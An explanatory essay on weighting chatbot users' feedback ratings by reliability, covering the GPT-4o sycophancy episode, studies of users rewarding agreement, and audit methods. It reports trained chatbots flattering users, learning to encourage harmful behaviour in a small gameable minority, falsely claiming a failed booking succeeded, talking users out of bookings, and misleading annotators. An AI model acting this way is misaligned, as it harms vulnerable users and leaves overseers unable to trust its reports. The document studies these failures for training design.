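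The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them was the new reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs ratings were one of several suspected causes.

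User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that relies on users' reactions can't reveal a mistake that those users share.

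Weighting users by attentiveness or agreement would probably not have helped, and could have made things worse. Suppose attentive users pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and 30% of all labels are random clicks. The agreeable answer then receives 57% of all labels, a score advantage of 0.28. Removing the random clicks raises the advantage to 0.41.

Training magnifies this difference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by:

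e^(score difference / penalty strength)

Suppose 5% of the model's answers are agreeable at first, and the penalty strength is 0.1, a common setting. Training on all the labels raises that share to 47%, and training on only the attentive users' labels raises it to 75%. The filter removes inattentive users' labels as intended, but the remaining labels more clearly reflect the users' shared preference for agreeable answers.

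A different kind of user weight might have helped. OpenAI could have built a trusted set of pairs in which the agreeable answer was wrong, and given more weight to users who rejected that answer. This would work only if users differed substantially in how much they liked agreement and rated enough of these pairs for OpenAI to measure the difference.

Reducing the weight of all thumbs ratings is a more direct remedy, since OpenAI's explanation concerns the balance between reward signals. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before release and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Those tests evaluate the model's answers, so they don't require knowing which users are reliable.

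### What users reward

Experiments with real people support OpenAI's suspicion that users favour agreement. Hall and Hart published one such experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in detail in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It's people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

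People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had effects similar to those of the validating one.

As Lee notes, the experiment measured perceived learning and length of replies in a single conversation on one subject, so it doesn't show that challenging people improved their decisions. But it suggests that people can enjoy one chatbot more and learn more from another. A thumbs up probably reflects enjoyment more than learning.

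In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) and co-authors found that talking to a sycophantic model about a conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair it. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science*, Cheng (2026), reports that AI models affirm the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents do.

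Users may not realise that a chatbot is flattering them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on three experiments in which participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. A developer who asked users to flag biased answers might therefore collect complaints about the more candid model.

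Some of the harm also appears too late to affect a rating. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. The effect in its title concerns people's dealings with other people, so a thumbs up at the end of a chat can't measure it. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

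Preferring agreement isn't always a mistake, since someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort. It becomes a problem for training when the developer treats the resulting thumbs up as evidence that the advice was sound.

### Wrong answers that persuade

People also accept wrong AI answers to questions that have a correct answer. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes a report on experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

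The participants were using the AI's reasoning, not rating it. But if ratings followed the same pattern, adding raters would make the result worse, because a majority vote improves on one person's judgement only if people are right more often than wrong on that kind of item. One person would reject a faulty answer about 20% of the time. If people err independently on faulty answers, a majority vote of three people would reject it about 10% of the time, and a vote of eleven only about 1%.

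*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people recognise when they can't judge an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With that advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as participants without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

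Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made people rely less on the AI's advice and decline to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. A developer therefore shouldn't expect much from adding a "can't tell" button, and should be wary of treating a rater's stated confidence as a sign of reliability. The experiments used only questions that the AI got wrong, so they show how people respond to bad advice, not how accurate people are with AI in general.

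Training can make this problem worse by increasing the share of answers that exploit people's mistakes. According to a summary by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators about factual questions and code. A developer who measures raters' accuracy before training may therefore overestimate how accurately they will judge the trained model's answers.

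### Training that finds a susceptible minority

A weakness can also do damage when few users have it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as gambling, smoking or violence with a chatbot acting as a therapist. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded appropriate advice.

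When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It could tell them apart because each conversation included a short user profile, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

In follow-up tests in which half of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to target them just as well when the only clue in the profile was the user's favourite colour as when the profile mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and it had to rely on the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

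The training method helps explain how so few users could have so much influence. Each round used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. If the 2% of users who were gameable gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to about a third of the positive examples. A real platform might have a similar imbalance if susceptible people leave ratings more often than others.

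This 2% of users would be hard to detect with reliability scores, because they aren't careless or hostile, nobody else rates their conversations, and a model that has learned to please them will predict their ratings well. Giving each user equal weight doesn't help either, because the other 98% rate answers given to people like themselves, and those ratings don't correct how the chatbot learns to treat the 2%.

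Williams and colleagues tested two other defences, mostly with every user gameable:

| Defence | What it achieved | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total | Better scores on safety benchmarks | Most of the harmful behaviour remained |
| Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations | Less harm in several settings | Subtle manipulation, and borderline cases that still taught harmful behaviour |

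The second defence had an unexpected effect on a booking chatbot whose tool always failed, though users couldn't see the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped this, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often failed to classify this as harmful.

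Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the harm. They often showed no change even when all users were gameable, and when 2% were, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A test won't trigger the harmful behavior if it lacks the cues that identify susceptible users.

These results show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would. The users were language models instructed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup, such as a booking tool that always fails, are unrealistic. The chatbots were small and are now old, although the same kinds of harm appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

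### Users who ask because they don't know

In the booking example, no user can see whether the booking went through. Ordinary questions pose the same problem, since people frequently ask a question because they don't know the answer. This weakens Cai and Li's argument that the person who wrote a prompt is often well placed to judge the answer.

Users know what they were trying to do, whether an explanation made sense to them and whether they liked its tone. A programmer can also run the code to see whether it works. But someone who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine usually can't tell a correct figure from a plausible wrong one, however carefully they read.

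This also makes a user's expertise a poor guide to how well they judge answers to their own questions. Suppose Omar, a pharmacist, knows 90% of the relevant facts about medicines. He always judges an answer correctly when he knows the fact and guesses when he doesn't. On randomly chosen questions about medicines, he would be right 95% of the time. But if 80% of the questions he asks a chatbot are about facts he doesn't know, he is right about only 60% of the answers he rates.

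A developer who tested Omar on general pharmacy questions would give his ratings a log-odds weight of 2.94 instead of the correct 0.41. Even 0.41 is too high if his guesses are worse than chance. If confident wrong answers persuade him, his accuracy on his own questions could fall below 50%.

Experts may be most useful as raters when they ask about things they already know, such as when they test a chatbot or want help writing up familiar material. A developer could check this by having other experts review a sample of answers to users' own questions, rather than quizzing users separately.

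Asking users for feedback again after a delay would help in some cases. A traveller learns at the airport that there is no booking, and a programmer may discover a bug a week after approving the code. But many people won't reply, and some errors never become visible. If a patient recovers despite taking a slightly wrong dose, both the patient and the chatbot's developer may conclude that the advice was right.

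### Modelling what raters don't know

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes building annotators' ignorance into the preference model. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods.

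A simplified model shows both the appeal of this approach and its main difficulty. Suppose two answers differ in style and in factual accuracy, and a rater notices only a share κ (kappa) of the difference in accuracy. If a and b measure how much the rater cares about style and accuracy, then:

log-odds of choosing A = a·(style difference) + κ·b·(accuracy difference)

An ordinary reward model learns the product κ·b and uses it in place of b, the value people place on accuracy. If the product is 0.2 and κ is 0.25, dividing the product by κ gives a b of 0.8. The adjusted reward model would then give accuracy four times as much weight, as raters would if they could see every error.

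Raters' choices reveal only the product of κ and b. If κ were 0.1 instead, the same data would imply a b of 2. Raters who don't care about errors therefore look the same in the data as raters who care but can't see them. Dividing by κ also multiplies the statistical error, so a κ of 0.25 requires 16 times as many ratings as a κ of 1 for the same precision. If κ is zero, the ratings contain no information about accuracy, and no adjustment can recover it. If false answers are more persuasive than true ones, κ is negative, and a developer who assumed it was positive would learn to prefer falsehoods.

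The developer therefore has to estimate κ from outside evidence, such as expert checks on answers that users have already rated. It would also need a separate estimate for each kind of question. Modelling knowledge gaps is most promising where raters notice some errors and the developer can measure how many. For questions that users can't judge at all, the developer needs another source of information about accuracy, though it can still learn about tone and clarity from their ratings.

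It may be easier to close the gap before users rate. The workshop paper lists two existing ideas: asking annotators only questions they can easily answer, and giving them an AI assistant. A chatbot company can't choose its users' questions, and Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant's wrong advice could mislead people further. But a company can show users direct evidence, such as the booking tool's error message or the result of running the code. In Williams and colleagues' booking example, the error message would have exposed the chatbot's lie to users before they rated it.

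## Turning estimates into training weights and testing them

A fitted model gives each user a reliability score, but training requires a weight for each rating. If the developer used the raw scores as weights, new users who scored well by chance would count too much, and a few users who submit many ratings could outweigh everyone else. Errors in the fitted model would also directly affect the chatbot.

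### From a score to a weight

Suppose the developer knows the correct judgement for a few of the answers that each user has rated. Ravi was right on 4 of 4 and Sara on 80 of 100. Their raw accuracies would put Ravi first, and the log-odds formula would give him an infinite weight. The developer should therefore start by shrinking the scores towards the population average, using a shared prior fitted to its own users, as described earlier. A Beta(7,3) prior treats every user as if they had already been right seven times and wrong three times:

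Ravi: (7 + 4) / (10 + 4) = 0.786

Sara: (7 + 80) / (10 + 100) = 0.791

The two now score almost the same, but Ravi's score is much less certain. If both got their next four wrong, his would fall to 0.61 and hers only to 0.76.

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system that shrinks votes in this way, although it scores notes rather than voters. Each stored note for coding agents has a score from 0 to 10, and each identity gets one vote per note. Four unanimous votes raise a new note's score from 7.0 to 7.71, whereas without the prior they would raise it to 10.

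The next step is to turn the score into a weight. Log-odds weights are best when several people vote on one answer. When each rating concerns a different answer and most pairs are close calls, the best weight is roughly proportional to the user's edge over chance, 2p − 1, which is also their attentiveness η. A user with half the edge supplies half the signal and about the same noise. For ratings with weights w, the value of the data is then proportional to:

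(Σwη)² / Σw²

We can use this formula to compare weighting with removal. The table uses Cai and Li's two types of user, with an η of 0.98 or 0.2, and assumes that the developer knows each user's type. Each figure is the amount of equally weighted data that would be as useful as the data under that method.

| Share of users who are attentive | Equal weights | Remove casual users | Weight by η |
|---|---|---|---|
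| 80% | 100% | 113% | 114% |
| 50% | 100% | 138% | 144% |

With perfect knowledge of users' reliability, weighting is barely better than removal. (The formula ignores one advantage of removal: random labels also shrink the learned score differences.) The choice matters more when reliability scores are uncertain, because a small error can push a user below a cut-off and discard all their ratings, but would change a weight only slightly. Weighting is therefore the better default, and the developer can reserve removal for accounts with strong evidence of automation or sabotage, since many such accounts could still have a large combined influence on one topic even with low weights.

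Simple update rules can erase the differences that scores are meant to capture. In the production system behind *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, each annotator starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 when they don't, within limits of 0 and 2. Anyone who agrees more often than not drifts toward the upper limit. In the long run, an annotator who agrees 60% of the time averages a weight of about 1.8, and one who agrees 95% of the time averages about 2.0. If agreement equalled accuracy, their log-odds weights would be 0.41 and 2.94. In the paper's simulation, this rule barely improved on majority vote.

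### Limiting each account's influence

Imagine a platform with 1,000 raters, of whom 990 leave five ratings each and ten leave 500 each. The ten heavy raters supply half of the data. The effective sample size shows how much this concentration matters:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the total weight of one user's ratings. If everyone had the same total, the formula would give 1,000. Without a cap it gives 9,950² / 2,524,750, or about 39.

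| Most ratings counted per account | Ratings counted | Share from the ten heaviest raters | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9,950 | 50% | 39 |
| 50 | 5,450 | 9% | 597 |
| 20 | 5,150 | 4% | 923 |

Reliability weights can make the concentration worse, because only heavy raters have enough history for their weights to rise far above the average. If the ten heavy raters had a weight of 0.8 per rating and everyone else had 0.4, the effective number of users without a cap would fall from 39 to 22.

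A cap throws away information if a user's errors are independent of one another, but they seldom are, since the same tastes and blind spots affect many of a person's ratings. If ρ is the correlation between one user's errors, n of their ratings are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between one user's rating errors is 0.1, five ratings from that user count as 3.6 independent ratings, and 500 count as 9.8. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, or ten in this case, which gives the developer a basis for capping each user's influence. The developer can estimate ρ by checking how often a user who is wrong on one audited answer is also wrong on others.

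Two studies of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, support spreading influence across many users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on feedback from 1,268 users with one trained on a similar amount of data from just ten. An AI judge preferred the model trained on more users more often. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares two series of reward models trained on datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The series with more users did better at every size. Both studies took their feedback from users' next messages rather than clicks. More users also bring more varied prompts, so the gains may come as much from the prompts as from the judgements.

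The developer should also cap the total weight of each group of linked accounts, since an attacker can otherwise avoid the per-account limit by opening more accounts. Shared payment details are good evidence of a link. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because a whole university may use one, so it justifies only a looser cap. Limiting a group's average weight is not enough. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) rescales its annotators' weights to average 1 within each team to stop any team from dominating, but a team of fifty still has ten times the total weight of a team of five.

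Finally, the developer should correct the mix of topics. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that often at most a few percent of interactions get explicit feedback, with dissatisfied users over-represented. It weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback. If code makes up 10% of chats but 40% of ratings, each code rating gets a quarter of its previous weight. This doesn't correct for who chooses to rate within a topic. It can also push some accounts back over their caps, so the developer may have to repeat the capping and reweighting a few times.

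### Checking the scores before training

A developer can test the method on simulated users whose true reliability it knows. The simulation should copy the number of votes per user from the platform's records, because most real users cast few votes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) excluded over 10,000 Chatbot Arena users by requiring at least five preference pairs per person, and further filters left only 131.

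If true accuracies follow the Beta(7,3) distribution and the developer knows the right answer to every item, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is √(n / (n + 10)), where n is the number of items per user. That gives 0.91 with 50 items, 0.58 with five and 0.41 with two. Any method that has to infer the right answers will do worse. The simulation should also include shared mistakes and differences between subjects, because a method tested only on data that fit its assumptions will look better than it is.

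The second check is whether the fitted model reproduces the agreement in the real ratings. The developer could ask several volunteers to rate the same answers, and should compare a pattern that wasn't used to fit the model. In the earlier example, ten raters are each right 70% of the time and all judge 10% of answers alike, so any two of them agree 62% of the time. A model with independent mistakes can match that figure by raising everyone's accuracy to 75%, but the shared mistakes show up in the unanimous votes, which the model predicts on 5% of answers when the real figure is 12.5%. A mirror-image solution would still pass this check, because it predicts the same ratings as the truth.

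### Comparing the weights with simpler methods

Equal weights are the most important comparison, since they require no estimation and no user histories. *LADDER* (2026), which estimates a language model's strengths in different domains from noisy feedback, found that methods that model reliability don't always beat simple counts. Correcting every wrong label raised the average score for simple counts across 18 models from 0.852 to 0.886, and filling in the missing labels as well raised it to 1.000. A developer in that position would gain more by getting more people to rate than by estimating which raters are reliable.

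Removing data can improve on equal weights for reasons unrelated to who supplied it, so the developer should also test removing the same number of users at random, matched to the original group by number of ratings. If users are weighted instead of removed, the equivalent test is to shuffle the weights among users with similar histories, which leaves the effective sample size almost unchanged. If the shuffled weights work just as well, the scores contain no useful information about individuals.

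Filtering individual examples is a stronger alternative. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it on the rewrites. This raised the model's win rate in their user-based evaluation by 2.5 points without a filter and by 23.4 points when reward models removed the poor examples.

Peng and colleagues corrected only about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000, all from cases where a user had complained after the chatbot rightly refused a request. The correction raised their smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was right. But accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where the prompt was harmless and the helpful answer was right, a drop that the paper's discussion does not address. A user-level weight would have been too coarse here, since people who complain about a refusal may rate everything else reliably.

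Filters of this kind don't always work. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove similar complaints from Meta's heart data, but they dropped the filter after seeing only marginal improvement.

### Getting known answers from private chats

These comparisons are unreliable if the test labels share the users' mistakes, so the developer needs a set of trusted labels. Hired annotators are easy to test against such a set. *Crowd-OM* (2026), which has annotators judge whether two database terms mean the same thing, hides pairs with clear answers among the ordinary ones. Some of these pairs are obvious because the names match, and others are harder because the names differ. A chatbot company has to find questions with known answers among those people already ask.

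A program can check some tasks automatically by running code, redoing a calculation or confirming that a quotation appears in the document the user supplied. This is inexpensive, and the developer may not need anyone to read the chat. But it covers only certain subjects, and the users who ask about them may not be typical. If the developer used these checks to score Nadia, the doctor from earlier, it would learn about her judgement of code but not of medicine. Automatic checks also miss much of what users care about. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, so a thumbs down on working code isn't necessarily a mistake.

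Expert review covers more subjects but requires the user's consent to read the conversation. The developer should ask for consent after the user has rated the answer, because people who expect a reviewer may rate more carefully than usual. Users who consent will differ from those who refuse. Suppose health questions make up 20% of ratings, and 5% of the people who ask them consent, compared with 30% of everyone else. Health will then make up only 4% of the reviewed answers. Giving each health answer six times the weight of the others restores the 20% share, but reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 reviewed answers to 600. Weighting also can't make up for the absence of the most private health questions if nobody consents to share them. Experts also may not know what the user wanted.

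The developer should score users on one set of items and test the trained model on a different set. Otherwise, a user who was lucky on the trusted set would gain weight, and the same luck would make the weights look good in the test.

### How large the audit must be

Suppose equal weights give a reward model that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs, and the new weights raise this to 72%. If the developer tests each model on separate items, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of items for each model is:

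n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28] / 0.02²

This comes to about 8,000 items for each model, or 16,000 in all. Testing both models on the same items is much cheaper, because only the items where they disagree affect the comparison. If d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − 0.02²] / 0.02²

| Share of items where exactly one model is right | Items needed in total |
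|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 20% | about 3,900 |
| 41% (as if the models were unrelated) | about 8,100 |

Two reward models trained on the same ratings with different weights will probably agree on most items, so the first two rows are more realistic.

These figures assume that the test labels are correct. If the labels are right only 70% of the time, with random errors, a true gain of 2 points shows up as 0.8, and the test needs about 12,000 items instead of 2,000. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, shows a similar effect with real labels. Three annotators judged each pair of answers from user traffic. When the test used one annotator's labels, training appeared to raise a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. The model was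 trained on single labels, so the noise harmed the test more than the training. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, though, so an audit that used only them would miss the pairs that are hard to judge.

In Meta's live test of the heart classifier, Han and colleagues assigned users at random to different models but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent. Hearts from one person are probably correlated, which would increase the variance. A 17% increase would be enough to make the 9.7% rise in hearts statistically insignificant, and ten prompts per user with a correlation of about 0.02 would cause that. The 28% rise would remain significant even with much stronger correlation.

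### Groups of users and planted attackers

Results can improve on average but get worse for a particular group. Before training, the developer should compare each group's share of the total weight with its share of the ratings, grouping by language, region and subject. If a group's share of the weight is much smaller, the group may contain more careless users, or the method may treat unusual preferences as errors.

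Nie and colleagues corrected a reward model that favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. If that model had also been used to score users, it would have lowered the weight of Hindi speakers who rightly rejected the English answers. Only an audit within the group can show whether such users disagree with the reward model because it is biased or because they are careless. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a research proposal, leaves open how much audited evidence each group needs and when error estimates from one language apply to another. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 300 items per group under the paired formula if the models differ on 10% of items. A developer could manage that for its main languages but not for every combination of language and subject.

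Planted accounts test how well the weighting withstands deliberate attacks. The developer copies its data, adds simulated attackers and runs the whole process in isolation, so that the false ratings never reach the real chatbot. The attackers should rate honestly at first and then lie about one subject, both from a single account and from many. Suppose 20 accounts each leave ten honest ratings and ten lies about one drug, and genuine users have left 50 ratings on that drug. A cap of 20 ratings per account would exclude none of the lies. The 200 lies would be only 0.2% of a dataset of 100,000 ratings, but 80% of the ratings on the drug. The developer should therefore measure the attackers' share of the weight on their target and check whether the trained model repeats the false claim. It should also run the attack with equal weights for comparison, because a method that gives attackers more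 weight for their honest ratings could do worse than equal weighting.

### When weights shape the next round of ratings

Users rate the answers that the current model gives them, so the weights used in one round of training affect the data collected for the next. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trained successive versions of a small model on planning solutions that earlier versions had produced and that had passed a check. The number of problems the model solved more than doubled within five generations. The paper warns that when users select the outputs, they in effect set a reward that developers may find hard to control.

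Weights could drift over repeated rounds of training. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the developer weights each user by how often the previous model's preferences matched theirs. If each new model learns the weighted share of votes, the odds in favour of short answers grow by half each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
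| Weight of users who prefer short answers | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

Users' tastes haven't changed, and no single round looks alarming. The drift would be faster if people who like long answers stopped using the chatbot. A developer can check for drift before deploying the weights by simulating several rounds with a fixed population. In live use, the developer could train a second model with equal weights each round and compare both models on a trusted set that neither the users nor the model helped to choose.

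Meta's experience shows that real feedback loops can go wrong even without user weights. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. After the strongest training on hearts, the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some chatbots said goodbye in turn after turn. If those farewells had earned more hearts, another round of training would have made them even more common.

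In Nie and colleagues' twelfth version, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new chatbot's answers higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of overfitting. A developer could watch for a similar gap between a reward model trained on weighted ratings and one trained on the trusted set.

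Judges also become less accurate as they age. Nie and colleagues' September 2024 reward model was right on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.2% of October's. If this model were used to judge users, someone who was right 90% of the time would agree with it on about 68% of the September pairs and 56% of the October ones, compared with 50% for someone who guessed. The developer therefore has to re-estimate reliability with a new judge in each round, or careful users will seem to become less reliable.

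### What developers have published

A search for deployments and audits from 2025 and 2026 found no chatbot developer that reports weighting individual users' feedback by estimated reliability. Companies may do so privately, but there is no public evidence that it works at scale. Community Notes is the closest public example, but its raters judge notes, not chatbot answers.

The published chatbot systems adjust the data in other ways. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples. They also limited each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations in the training data, which keeps popular characters from dominating but doesn't limit heavy users. Jin and colleagues came slightly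 closer to weighting individual users by keeping only those with enough history and meaningful feedback, but they did this to a research dataset. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction reweights signals rather than users.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats every Chatbot Arena vote as a separate user because its data doesn't identify voters. A company could make its weights easier to judge, without releasing anyone's conversations, by publishing the effective number of users, each language's share of the weight before and after the adjustment, and the trained model's accuracy compared with that of a model trained with equal weights.
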